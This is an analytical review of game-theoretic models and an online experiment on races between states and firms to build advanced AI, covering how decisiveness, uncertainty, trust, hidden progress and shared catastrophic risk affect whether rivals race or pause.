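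The effect is easiest to see with two states that know they are equal and that regard the other's victory as no better than a disaster. Near a tie, a small cut in safety raises a state's chance of winning by *m*/4 times the size of the cut, and each extra win is worth *s*, the state's safety level. The cut also raises the chance of disaster by its full size in the half of cases in which the state would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *m* × *s*/4 = 1/2, so each state chooses a safety level of 2/*m*, or full safety if *m* is 2 or less. The chance of disaster is then zero at *m* = 2, 50 per cent at *m* = 4 and 90 per cent at *m* = 20. The states' hostility is the same in all three cases, and they take fewer precautions as *m* rises only because the same cut in safety adds more to their chance of winning.

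Emery-Xu and colleagues also found, more generally, that greater decisiveness usually means greater danger. But they found that Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information holds only in some races. A state that learns its rival's capability may discover that the two are close, and cut corners to win. It may also discover that they are far apart, in which case the laggard gains little by cutting corners and the leader doesn't need to. The first effect is stronger in highly decisive races, so it is safer there for each state to know only its own capability. In less decisive races, it is safer if both states' capabilities are public. In their main numerical example, with high enmity, the switch comes at *m* = 6.

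In that example, openness adds little risk when *m* is infinite, since Armstrong and colleagues' formulas then give a risk of about 49.5 per cent whether capabilities are public or private. States that do not know even their own capability are still at least as safe as states that do, and this part of the earlier result holds at every level of decisiveness. It has little practical use, because a government can hardly avoid knowing how good its own laboratories are.

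Whether rivals in AI should reveal their progress therefore depends on *m*, which nobody has measured. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect *m* to be low when researchers are still searching among many ideas, and high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. Frontier AI fits both descriptions. Developers mostly improve on known methods, which suggests that *m* is high in the race to the next model, but it is far less clear that a lead in today's models would decide who builds ASI.

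The historical cases in Emery-Xu and colleagues' paper are suggestive at best. They were chosen to fit each combination of a small or large gap with public or private knowledge, so they show how the mechanism could work, not how often it does. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States could see that it was close behind. It sped up its repeatedly delayed satellite programme and launched its first satellite four months later. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme and assembled its first bomb in 1979. This did not set off a race, although the country's relations with both superpowers were poor. But its neighbours had little capacity to join a nuclear race, whatever they knew.

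A better illustration is the growth of decisiveness within a single project. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the American government to forecast how long the remaining work would take. It then increased funding enormously and paid less attention to safety. However, the outbreak of war and the fear of a German bomb would explain much of this without any change in *m*.

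States act on how decisive they believe a race is, and they may not be right. Exaggerated claims that progress is fast and certain could therefore make a race more dangerous than the technology itself would. Even a state that considers the race close to a lottery might cut corners if it thinks its rival considers the race decisive and will act accordingly.

A wide gap between rivals does not always lower the risk, either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky races between states, a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable will not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues report a related result by Stafford and co-authors, in which a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high, since a bitter enemy that is far behind may have no option left except to act recklessly.

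### Pausing under uncertainty

States in these two models choose their precautions on a sliding scale. In the May 2026 preprint by Roussel and colleagues, each state can only race or pause. If a state races and wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. Pausing avoids that risk but slows the state down. The four variables are Δ (the capability gap), *W* (the winner's advantage), *C* (the cost of an uncontrolled ASI) and σ (technological uncertainty).

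Depending on these values, the two states are in one of four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, both pause. The Trust world corresponds to Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses because it is likely to win anyway and fears catastrophe, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. In Preemption, both race. The name is a little misleading. Preemption normally means acting early only because a rival might, but equal states in this world would race even if they knew that the rival was pausing.

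Their main finding about uncertainty is that a moderate amount widens the range in which pausing is rational. The arithmetic is easiest for two equal states in a winner-takes-all race (*W* = 1). A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a catastrophe −*C*.

If both pause, each wins half the time, which is worth 0.5. If only one races, its speed raises its chance of winning to about 82 per cent when σ is 0.1. Each win is then worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*, because it is safe 85 per cent of the time. Racing alone is therefore worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), which is less than 0.5 once *C* exceeds about 1.6. When σ is 0.2, the lone racer wins only 68 per cent of the time, so it prefers to pause once *C* exceeds about 0.8. The same method gives the point at which a state would pause even if its rival races.

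| Equal states, *W* = 1 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | *C* below 1.6 | *C* below 0.8 |
| Either both pause or both race | *C* from 1.6 to 8.9 | *C* from 0.8 to 2.2 |
| Both pause | *C* above 8.9 | *C* above 2.2 |

Doubling σ thus halves how bad a catastrophe must be for mutual pausing to become stable. When σ is 0.2, each state pauses whatever the other does if a catastrophe is a little more than twice as bad as victory is good. An unequal race is harder to stop. If the frontrunner leads by 0.2 and σ is 0.1, the frontrunner would pause alone once *C* is about 1.4, but the laggard keeps racing unless *C* is at least about 3.6. When σ is 0.2, the laggard stops racing at about 1.6.

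In Roussel and colleagues' model, σ measures noise in who wins, although they describe it in the main text as uncertainty about whether ASI is possible and conclude that such uncertainty strengthens the case for cooperation. In the appendix, σ appears only in the formula for the frontrunner's chance of winning, which is 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)) when both sides choose the same option. This is Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula with σ in place of 1/*m*. The two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, so somebody always gets ASI, and the result is again about decisiveness.

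Doubt about whether ASI is feasible would not change whether racing or pausing is better in this model. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that nobody can build ASI. If nobody can, racing and pausing lead to the same result, because the model includes no loss from a failed attempt. The doubt therefore only shrinks the expected difference between the two options. Real states do lose something when an attempt fails, so doubt about feasibility could discourage them from racing, but Roussel and colleagues do not model those losses.

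When both states "pause" in this model, one of them still wins, with its usual advantage over the loser. Mutual pausing therefore means that ASI still arrives, but safely. The result is evidence against the claim that self-interested states must rush. It is weaker evidence about whether they would accept a lasting prohibition, which would deprive the frontrunner of a victory it expects.

Roussel and colleagues say that certainty encourages a confident frontrunner to race. But their own formulas suggest that a frontrunner has nothing to gain from racing when σ is close to zero and its lead is larger than the speed it gives up by pausing, because it would win even if it paused and the laggard raced. Certainty is dangerous mainly when the two sides are close enough for a lone racer to change the result.

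They also leave out ignorance about who is ahead, since they assume both states know the size of the gap. They conjecture that such ignorance would make a moratorium easier, in line with the work of Armstrong and colleagues. The work of Emery-Xu and colleagues suggests that this would depend on how decisive the race is.

### An illustration with and without a sure winner

An example with invented numbers shows how uncertainty about who would win can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. If both sides hold back, nobody wins, unlike in the model of Roussel and colleagues, and each side gets 1. A safe win is worth 2, a safe loss 0.2 and a catastrophe 0. If either side races, there is a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe. If both race, they are equally likely to win. A side that holds back while the other races keeps a slower programme going, so it still has some chance of winning.

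Both racing is worth 0.75 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.825 to each side.

Suppose first that a lone racer wins 90 per cent of the time. Racing alone is worth 0.75 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 1.365. The side that holds back gets 0.75 × (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.285.

If a lone racer wins only 60 per cent of the time, racing alone is worth 0.75 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.96, and holding back against a racer is worth 0.75 × (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.69.

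| What A gets | Lone racer wins 90% | Lone racer wins 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 1 | 1 |
| A races, B holds back | 1.365 | 0.96 |
| A holds back, B races | 0.285 | 0.69 |
| Both race | 0.825 | 0.825 |

In the 90 per cent column, A does better by racing whether the other side holds back (1.365 against 1) or races (0.825 against 0.285). Both sides therefore race and get 0.825, although each would get 1 if both held back, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

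At a 60 per cent chance, A's best reply to restraint is restraint, which is worth 1, while racing is worth 0.96. Its best reply to racing is still to race, which is worth 0.825, while restraint is worth 0.69. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, and the game is a trust dilemma. A's best reply to restraint changes at a chance of about 63 per cent, where racing alone is also worth 1.

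When a lone racer wins 60 per cent of the time, mutual restraint is possible, but a race remains quite likely. A gains only 0.04 by holding back if B does the same, and loses 0.135 if B races. A therefore needs to be at least 77 per cent sure that B will hold back, compared with 11 per cent in Katzke and Futerman's example. If the result were noisier, and a lone racer won only 55 per cent of the time, 39 per cent would be enough.

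Both sides in this example know that the chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent, and each can see afterwards what the other did. Other models deal with unknown danger and hidden progress.

### Agreeing before anyone knows the winner

Even in the 90 per cent column, each side would rather have mutual restraint (1) than a mutual race with even odds (0.825). Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, bases a political argument on this kind of comparison in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*. He thinks no state can have justified confidence today that it would win. Experts disagree even about what present systems can do. States don't know what their rivals have built or stolen, and sometimes they don't know what their own agencies know. In 2023, for example, the United States discovered that a Chinese hacking operation, Volt Typhoon, had been inside its critical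 infrastructure for years. And a lead in AI may not give a state a military advantage, since weapons have often performed unpredictably in their first war.

Drexler concludes that states should prefer arrangements that leave all of them secure, such as inspections that confirm limits on weapons without exposing technical secrets. He is more confident about the distant future than about next year, and he expects advanced AI eventually to make both inspection and large-scale defence much easier. His argument therefore allows for a "late pivot", in which states race in the near term and cooperate later.

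*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a working paper on coordination failures, makes a similar case in game-theoretic terms. It argues that behind a "veil of uncertainty" about who will win, every competitor, including the current leaders, expects an uncoordinated race to leave it worse off. Dasdan cites as evidence the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in early 2025 reached frontier-level reasoning with far more efficient training than its richer rivals. If money and chips do not guarantee a lead, the current leader cannot count on keeping its position.

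But Dasdan does not think this uncertainty stops anyone from racing. The paper treats AI as a case in which racing is better whatever the others do, as in the 90 per cent column. A competitor that doesn't know who will win has a reason to sign an agreement, but no reason to hold back alone or to keep the agreement when it can cheat unseen. Dasdan considers such an agreement close to hopeless for AI, because developers can hide training runs and copy software.

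The illustration suggests that inspection need not be perfect. Cheating is worthwhile if the cheater has a 90 per cent chance of winning, but not if the chance is below 63 per cent. An inspector could therefore remove the reason to cheat by catching the cheater early enough for the other side to respond and bring that chance down to 60 per cent. Nobody knows how early an inspector would have to catch cheating on AI, and the answer would again depend on how decisive a short head start is.

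Dasdan also raises the most damaging objection to the argument from uncertainty: it does not persuade a competitor who expects to win. In the illustration, suppose that A thinks it would win 70 per cent of the time even if both raced. It then values a mutual race at 0.75 × (0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 1.095, which is more than the 1 it would get from mutual restraint, so it would turn down the agreement. B may think the same about itself, in which case both would refuse, although they cannot both be right. If the true odds are even, each gives up 1 for a race worth 0.825.

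Governments act on the confidence they have, even if Drexler is right that nobody's confidence is justified. A leader with more chips, more money and better models may also have fairly good grounds for thinking its chances are above 63 per cent.

Dasdan replies that a catastrophe would harm the winner too, and that even a decisive lead may be temporary, since rivals can copy or steal an AI system. The worse a catastrophe would be, the more the danger favours restraint. With the values above, a leader 90 per cent sure of winning would prefer mutual restraint only if the chance of catastrophe were above 45 per cent. But those values make catastrophe hardly worse than defeat. If catastrophe were worth −10 instead of 0, a 7 per cent chance would be enough for the leader to prefer restraint.

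Dasdan admits that this reply requires competitors to take the danger seriously, and calls that assumption the more tenuous part of the case. Risk aversion may even lead a government to race, if it sees falling behind as certain and immediate but catastrophe as remote and only possible.

Removing the uncertainty might not help either. Drexler warns that if it became clear who was winning, the losing side might see its defeat as a threat to its existence and respond with force, possibly nuclear. One option he mentions is a nuclear explosion at high altitude off the rival's coast, which would destroy unprotected electronics far inland, including data centres, without directly killing anyone. The attacker would be gambling that the rival would respond in kind and go no further.

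## Race models in which the danger, the value or the rival's moves are unknown

When nobody knows what a project will be worth, a single investor often does best to wait. Suppose a company can spend 100 million dollars on a factory that it could never resell. In a year it will learn whether the factory is worth 180 million or 60 million, which are equally likely. Building today brings an average gain of 120 − 100 = 20 million. If the company waits, it will build only in the good case and gain 80 million half the time. That is 40 million on average, or about 36 million in today's money at an interest rate of 10 per cent, so the company should wait even though building today would also be profitable on average.

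The economists Dixit and Pindyck set out this theory in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). Waiting has value because it lets the investor avoid an irreversible mistake, so it is worth more when uncertainty is greater. If the factory might be worth 220 million or 20 million, building today still brings 20 million on average, but waiting is now worth about 55 million.

A rival can cancel the advantage of waiting. If the chance that another company will build during the year and take the whole market is above 45 per cent, waiting is worth less than 20 million and the company should build at once, which is preemption in its usual sense. In the more uncertain version, the threshold is 63 per cent, so uncertainty about value also makes competitors more willing to wait, though the effect is weaker than for a single investor. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*,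 cites a model by the economist Helen Weeds in which enough uncertainty leads both rivals in a research race to delay. Weeds compares them to marathon runners who pace one another and put off the sprint.

### The suicide region

Tan argues that an AI race is different because a mistake would harm everyone, including a player who waited. This model supports the inevitability claim more strongly than the others in this section.

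Two players can deploy AGI. The first to do so pays a cost *I*. With probability π the system is safe and worth *V* to its owner, and otherwise a catastrophe costs each player *D*. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

- Deploying first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Letting the rival deploy: −(1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Going first is better whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however bad the catastrophe would be. But deployment has a positive expected value only if π*V* is greater than *I* + (1 − π)*D*. Tan calls the range between these two conditions, where players deploy even though they expect to lose by it, the suicide region.

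Suppose *I* is 1, π is 0.8, *D* is 20 and *V* is 4. Deploying first is then worth 3.2 − 4 − 1 = −1.8, and letting the rival deploy is worth −4. A player expects a loss either way and deploys first because that loss is smaller. If *D* doubles to 40, the payoffs fall to −5.8 and −8. Going first is still better by 2.2, so the greater danger makes the players' behaviour more harmful without changing it. The suicide region also widens, from values of *V* between 1.25 and 6.25 to values between 1.25 and 11.25.

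In nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a state that refrains from a first strike normally survives. The harm from a nuclear war is therefore a reason only against striking, so greater harm makes a strike less attractive.

The result depends on three assumptions. One is that the catastrophe is equally likely and equally bad whoever deploys. Tan also considers a player who believes it is more careful than its rival. If the player puts the rival's chance of a safe system at 0.7 instead of 0.8, the advantage of going first rises from 2.2 to 4.2, or to 6.2 when *D* is 40. For such a player, a greater danger is a reason to hurry. Tan therefore expects that a limited AI disaster, often called a "warning shot", would not slow the race and might speed it up. By the same formula, a player who thought its rival more careful would become more willing to wait as the danger grew.

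The result also depends on the winner taking nearly everything. If the follower received half the prize, neither player would have a reason to go first. In the example, a binding promise to give the follower about 44 per cent of the prize would be enough to delay deployment until it was worthwhile for the two players together.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that the rival will deploy if you do not. If neither player deploys, there is no catastrophe and each gets 0, which is better than −1.8. Each player in the example would therefore hold back if it expected the other to do so, which makes the game a trust dilemma. Tan acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in a 2025 model for the RAND Corporation, found that mutual restraint is stable when the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race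 begins, and that once the race is under way, a player should take the rival's acceleration as given.

A player may be less certain that its rival will deploy. Let *q* be the probability that the rival deploys if the player holds back, and suppose that otherwise nobody deploys. Holding back is then worth −4*q*, so deploying, which is worth −1.8, is better only if *q* is above 45 per cent. If *D* is 40, *q* has to be above about 73 per cent, and if *D* is 400, above 97 per cent. The size of the catastrophe cancels out only if the player is certain that the rival will deploy. Otherwise, the worse the catastrophe, the surer the player has to be of that before deploying first is the better choice.

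This limits how far the model supports the claim that competition needs no foresight. The players can know little about how bad a catastrophe would be, but they must still know that the system is valuable enough to deploy and likely enough to be safe. They must also be nearly certain what the other side will do.

The model also doesn't show whether preemption outweighs the value of waiting. Tan lets the value of AGI fluctuate randomly, but the size of the fluctuations appears in neither condition, because each player compares only its payoffs at the moment of deployment. Tan leaves it to later research to value the option to wait. Tan suggests that the suicide region explains why the United States and China have sped up when, under the standard theory, uncertain competitors should delay. That may be so, but two governments that thought the danger was small would also speed up.

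### What the trust dilemma assumes about danger

Katzke and Futerman see the same winner-takes-all prize and the same shared catastrophe, but conclude that states can avoid the race. They assign a payoff of 2 to racing alone and 10 to mutual restraint, so they have to show that a state would be worse off racing even if its rival held back.

They argue that the assumption behind the race, that the first owner of ASI would gain a decisive military advantage, makes the race dangerous in three ways.

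A race to build ASI could start a war. To give one side decisive superiority, an ASI would have to be able to defeat the other side's nuclear deterrent. A nuclear-armed rival would therefore see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack data centres and chip factories before the ASI was finished, perhaps by cyberattack or with a limited strike. Katzke and Futerman find only three ways for the United States to avoid this risk. Its rivals might not realise what ASI can do, but then the United States would have nobody to race. The United States might keep the project secret, but power use and supply chains would be hard to hide. China might expect to win, but only if the race were so close that nobody would have time for precautions.

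The state could lose control of its own system. If capabilities grew slowly, other states would keep up, so a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap. Such a leap also leaves researchers the least time to develop methods of control.

Finally, the few people in charge of a controllable ASI would have the same advantage over their own country as that country had over its rivals, which could end democracy at home.

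This is a good reply to people who accept the premise about military advantage. But Katzke and Futerman conclude too quickly that a "non-negligible" chance of such outcomes is enough to make both states prefer restraint. They describe the three dangers as successive barriers a state must overcome. Suppose a state values racing alone at 20 if it overcomes all three and at 0 if it fails at any, and values mutual restraint at 10. It will hold back only if its chance of success is below one half. A state that gives itself an 80 per cent chance at each barrier has a 51 per cent chance of passing all three, so it races. At 75 per cent for each barrier, the total is 42 per cent, and it holds back. Governments with the same interests and nearly the same estimates could therefore disagree about whether racing alone is better than mutual restraint.

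Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case against the prisoner's dilemma also depends on the danger being high, but they consider more ways it could arise: a takeover by misaligned AGI, people using aligned AGI to seize power, preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. These depend on different assumptions, so a reason to doubt one is seldom a reason to doubt the others. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 23 per cent. A government could therefore be unsure about each danger and still be fairly confident that the total risk was high.

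They also question whether the winner would dominate everyone else. If it would not, racing is worth less. They accept that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible, partly because each side can influence the other's choices. A government that announces a race gives its rival a reason to join, and one that seeks an agreement may make its rival less likely to race.

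Tan and the two papers on the trust dilemma therefore disagree mostly about *q*. In all three, a player convinced that its rival is determined to race has, or may have, reason to race too. The dispute is over whether a player could, or should, be convinced. A model with a single choice between racing and restraint cannot show how such a belief forms, because in a real race each side can watch the other and respond.

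### When a firm cannot see its rival stop

In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms each improve their own technology at the same steady speed, and each chooses when to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. Its hazard rate, the chance of disaster per unit of time if none has happened yet, depends on the more advanced of the two technologies. The danger comes only from further development, so once both firms stop, it ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

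In the simplest version, each firm wants to continue as long as the rate at which its own progress raises its profits exceeds the hazard rate. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.5 a year and its rival's progress lowers them at 0.25. The hazard rate starts at 0.1 a year and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4 a year. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop after about four years, when the hazard rate reaches 0.5. At that point neither firm would want to continue alone, so a firm that knows only that its rival is rational can tell that if it stops, the rival will too.

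Even though the firms eventually stop, the chance of disaster within the four years is 63 per cent with these numbers. A monopolist would run the same risk. Two firms that could make a binding agreement would stop after 2.3 years, with a 31 per cent risk, because they would take into account that each one's progress reduces the other's profits.

The result changes if a firm that stops cannot count on its rival finding out quickly. The firm can no longer improve its technology, and it loses profits to the rival, which keeps racing. The danger continues until the rival learns of the stop. If the average delay is too long, neither firm gains by stopping first, and racing forever is an equilibrium that ends in certain disaster. Stopping together is also an equilibrium.

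In Fudenberg and Koh's main example, the hazard rate is a constant 1 a year, so each firm would want to stop immediately if the other did. Racing forever is an equilibrium if news takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. At a hazard rate of 0.55, that limit is 6 years. A greater danger makes firms willing to stop despite slower news, which is the opposite of its effect in Tan's suicide region. When news is faster than the limit, every equilibrium in this example ends with both firms stopping. Each still prefers the other to stop first, so they may delay, but the possible delay shrinks as news gets faster.

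Distrust does more damage than delayed news. Suppose each firm also fears that its rival is the type that never stops, whatever it sees. The table gives the results for the same example with an average delay of two years.

| Probability that the rival is rational | What rational firms do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Always race until disaster |
| About 9% to 17% | Either stop at once or race until disaster |
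| Above about 17% | Can stop at once, and become less likely to race forever as trust rises |

If each firm thinks there is an even chance that the other is rational, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4 per cent. Such modest trust is enough to make an endless race unlikely because disaster comes, on average, after only one year of development.

A small improvement in monitoring can also make matters worse, because it could destroy an agreement to stop that a large improvement would protect. A firm that can quickly detect its rival's stop loses little by carrying on until it has proof, so it has less reason to stop at the same time. If the probability that a rival is rational is about 8 per cent, stopping together is an equilibrium when news of a stop takes more than 2.3 years to arrive. With a delay between about 0.6 and 2.3 years, the firms always race, because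 each would rather wait for proof. With a still shorter delay, stopping first becomes worthwhile, since a rational rival will soon follow.

All of this assumes that the danger ends when development does. Fudenberg and Koh briefly consider a technology that remains dangerous to its owners after they stop improving it. A firm then cares about how much one more step would add to the danger it already faces. If the danger is severe but further development would not increase it, the firm gains nothing by stopping. Raising the danger by the same amount at every stage would even prolong the race, because firms that expect to lose everything soon have little left to protect.

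### Low, intermediate and high danger

In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never resume. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) lets firms slow down, pause and speed up again. The paper responds to proposals made that month to pace AI development. Its model also includes a safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions and rises steadily, but more slowly than firms can develop at full speed. Disaster is possible only when the leading firm is above the threshold, so firms run no risk if they keep level with it, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

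To see how the danger matters, suppose that a firm developing at full speed raises its own profits at a rate of 20 per cent a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 10 per cent a year. The safety threshold rises at half of full speed, and the hazard rate is constant above the threshold.

If both firms race, each one's profits grow at 20 − 10 = 10 per cent a year. If both pace, they grow at half that rate, 5 per cent. Racing together therefore adds 5 percentage points of growth. When the hazard rate is below 5 per cent a year, the firms prefer a race to mutual restraint, so they would race even if they trusted each other completely.

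If a firm takes its rival's course as given, racing instead of pacing adds 10 points to its own growth. When the hazard rate is between 5 and 10 per cent, this gain is worth the risk, but the 5 points that the firms would gain by racing together are not. There are then two equilibria, one in which both firms race and one in which both pace. Both firms prefer to pace, but neither can bring this about alone.

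Above 10 per cent, pacing is still an equilibrium and endless racing is not, if each firm's plan must make sense from any position it might reach. A firm that found itself ahead could gain by pacing for a while, even if its rival never slowed down, because the extra safety would be worth more than the lost lead.

This is the clearest disagreement with Tan's model, in which a greater danger changes nothing. Tan's players make one final decision and cannot prevent the catastrophe by waiting, because the rival will deploy anyway. Fudenberg and Koh's firms respond to each other over time, and the rival has the same reason to fear disaster. A firm can slow down if it expects the other to protect itself and, by doing so, protect them both.

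If the leading firm is already far above the safety threshold, though, safety would take too long to catch up, and the firm may race forever even though both firms would have paced from a safer start. Faster safety progress favours pacing, and so does patience, since a patient firm cares more about the dangers that come late in a race. But Tan cites Growiec and Prettner's result that people become more impatient when they think extinction is more likely, which works against pacing. Safety research might also slow down if capabilities did, because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report, some racing advocates argue that researchers need advanced systems to study. If those advocates are right, pacing would improve safety less than the model assumes.

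The firms also care only about profits, so a disaster costs them only their future earnings. In this example they still race when the hazard is 4 per cent a year, which would be far too high for most other people. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to pace if they took other people's losses into account.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

AI companies use their newest systems internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh assume that a new system affects profits and danger, and becomes visible to the rival, only after a fixed lag. In their model, each firm holds back because the other threatens to race if it doesn't. The lag lets a firm start racing unseen. By the time its rival responds, the firm has a lead that the rival can't close, because both are now developing at full speed. A longer lag allows a larger lead, which makes racing more tempting.

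With the numbers above and a discount rate of 12 per cent a year, the longest lag at which pacing can hold depends on the danger as follows.

| Hazard rate above the safety threshold | Longest lag at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Pacing never holds |
| 5.5% a year | 1.5 years |
| 7% a year | 6.5 years |
| 9% a year | 19 years |
| 10% a year or more | Any lag |

Secrecy therefore matters most when the danger is barely high enough to make pacing attractive. In that case, a two-year lag would break an agreement that a one-year lag would allow. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to companies' internal systems could shorten the lag. Even without secrecy, firms in the intermediate range could still race because each expected the other to.

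When the danger is high, the firms pace themselves without any threat. But when progress is hidden, both firms racing is an equilibrium at every lag and every level of danger, under a weaker definition of equilibrium that tests plans only from the starting position. When two level firms are racing, neither gains by slowing down alone, because the danger depends on whichever firm is ahead. The firm that slowed down would fall behind, and the danger would remain.

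In both of these models, firms can be unsure about each other but always know the hazard rate, which nobody knows for AI. The formulas suggest that not knowing it might encourage profit-seeking firms to race. In the same example, if the hazard rate is known to be 6 per cent, racing together is worth 12.5 times a firm's current yearly profit and pacing is worth 14.3 times, so the firms prefer to pace. Now suppose the rate is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 11 per cent. The average is still 6 per cent, but racing is worth 33 times current profit at the lower rate and 7.7 times at the higher one, or about 20.5 times on average. The firms now prefer to race, because the long run of growing profits at the lower rate more than makes up for the likely early disaster at the higher one.

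This effect depends on the danger continuing over time. In a single decision such as the trust dilemma, only the average estimate of the danger matters, not the spread around it. The effect also depends on firms being unable to learn the hazard rate safely. If a few years of pacing would reveal it, firms would have a reason to pace first and decide later, as the company in the opening example did when it waited a year before building its factory.

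### The most optimistic actor decides

Uncertainty can make development more likely even when nobody is competing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg described this problem in "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" (2016). Several actors all want what is best for the world, and each has the power to do something that affects everyone, such as releasing a dangerous technology. Each estimates the value of the action separately and imperfectly. If any one of them can act alone, whether the action happens depends on the most favourable estimate.

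Suppose that developing a technology would do more harm than good, and that each actor estimates its value with a normally distributed error. If the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, an actor will misjudge it as positive 16 per cent of the time. If five actors judge independently, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58 per cent.

| Number of actors who can go ahead alone | Chance that at least one does |
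|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

With 20 actors, a harmful technology is nearly certain to appear, even though each would hold back 84 per cent of the time. This looks very much like inevitability, but it comes from errors in judging the technology's value, not from competition or selfishness, so better foresight would help. If the errors were half as large, the true value would be two standard deviations below zero, and the chance of the technology appearing with five actors would fall from 58 to 11 per cent.

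Bostrom and his co-authors recommended that an actor give weight to the judgment of others who could have acted and did not. If four equally well-informed actors have declined the same technology, that is evidence that a fifth who favours it is mistaken. A majority rule would work even better than individual caution, because with five actors the chance that at least three misjudge the value as positive is only 3 per cent.

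As with the optimistic funders of a costly project, the effect is weaker when there are few actors or when they share their errors. If all five always made the same error, the chance would fall back to 16 per cent. Copying and falling costs could strengthen the curse for AI by increasing the number of people who can build an advanced system.

The direction also depends on who can act alone. Suppose a beneficial technology has a true value one standard deviation above zero, and any one of five actors can block it. By the same arithmetic, the chance that at least one does is 58 per cent. If building advanced AI requires the consent of several governments or suppliers, their errors make development less likely, even where it would do good.

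Tan uses the term "unilateralist's curse" differently, for each player's tendency to trust its own safety work more than its rival's. The two problems can occur together, because a developer that overestimates its own precautions will also overestimate the value of going ahead. But Tan's version requires a rival to beat, while in the original version a well-intentioned actor may go ahead alone.

The table lists how each kind of uncertainty affects development in these models, including the two extensions worked out above.

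| Model | What is uncertain | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Single investor | Value of an irreversible project | Delay |
| Investor with a rival | Whether the rival will act first | Earlier action, if the chance is high enough |
| Tan | Size of the shared catastrophe | None, if the rival is sure to deploy |
| Tan, extended | Whether the rival will deploy | Restraint, more so as the danger grows |
| Katzke and Futerman | Whether the other side will hold back | Racing |
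| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Which of several independent dangers is real | Restraint, if the total danger is high |
| *Racing to Ruin* | Whether the rival has stopped | Racing becomes possible when news is slow |
| *Racing to Ruin* | Whether the rival is rational | Racing, and certain disaster when trust is very low |
| *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | The rival's hidden progress | Racing at intermediate danger, if the lag is too long |
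| *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, extended | The hazard rate | Racing, if firms care only about profits and cannot learn the rate by waiting |
| Unilateralist's curse | Whether the technology is good or bad | Development if any one actor can go ahead, delay if any one can block |

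## Experiments on how people behave in risky races

Players in a race model choose their best reply. To see what real people do, Fernández Domingos and Han paid strangers to race each other online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants, and 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules.

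Two players each run a company developing a technology. In every round, they simultaneously choose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moves a company forward 1 step, while Unsafe moves it 1.5 steps and earns a few pence more that round. Each round from the fifth onward has a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so the race lasts nine rounds on average. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

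The winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this is the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe. If the maximum is 60 per cent, someone who wins after choosing Unsafe in half the rounds has a 30 per cent chance of losing everything. The loser keeps the pence from each round and faces no risk of a setback. Different groups of participants played with a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

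Players could see each other's past choices, progress and accumulated risk, so they knew exactly how dangerous the race was. But they did not know how long it would last or what their rival would do next.

The table gives average earnings for players who make the same choice in every round, converted into pounds from Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas.

| What A can expect | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
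|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | £1.18 | £1.18 | £1.18 |
| A always Unsafe, B always Safe | £2.19 | £0.97 | £0.24 |
| A always Safe, B always Unsafe | £0.11 | £0.11 | £0.11 |
| Both always Unsafe | £1.22 | £0.54 | £0.14 |

At the 10 per cent level, Unsafe is better whatever the other player does, and two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones. At 60 and 90 per cent, the game is a trust dilemma. At the 60 per cent level, a player should choose Safe only if they are at least 68 per cent sure that the other will too, while at the 90 per cent level they need to be only 3 per cent sure.

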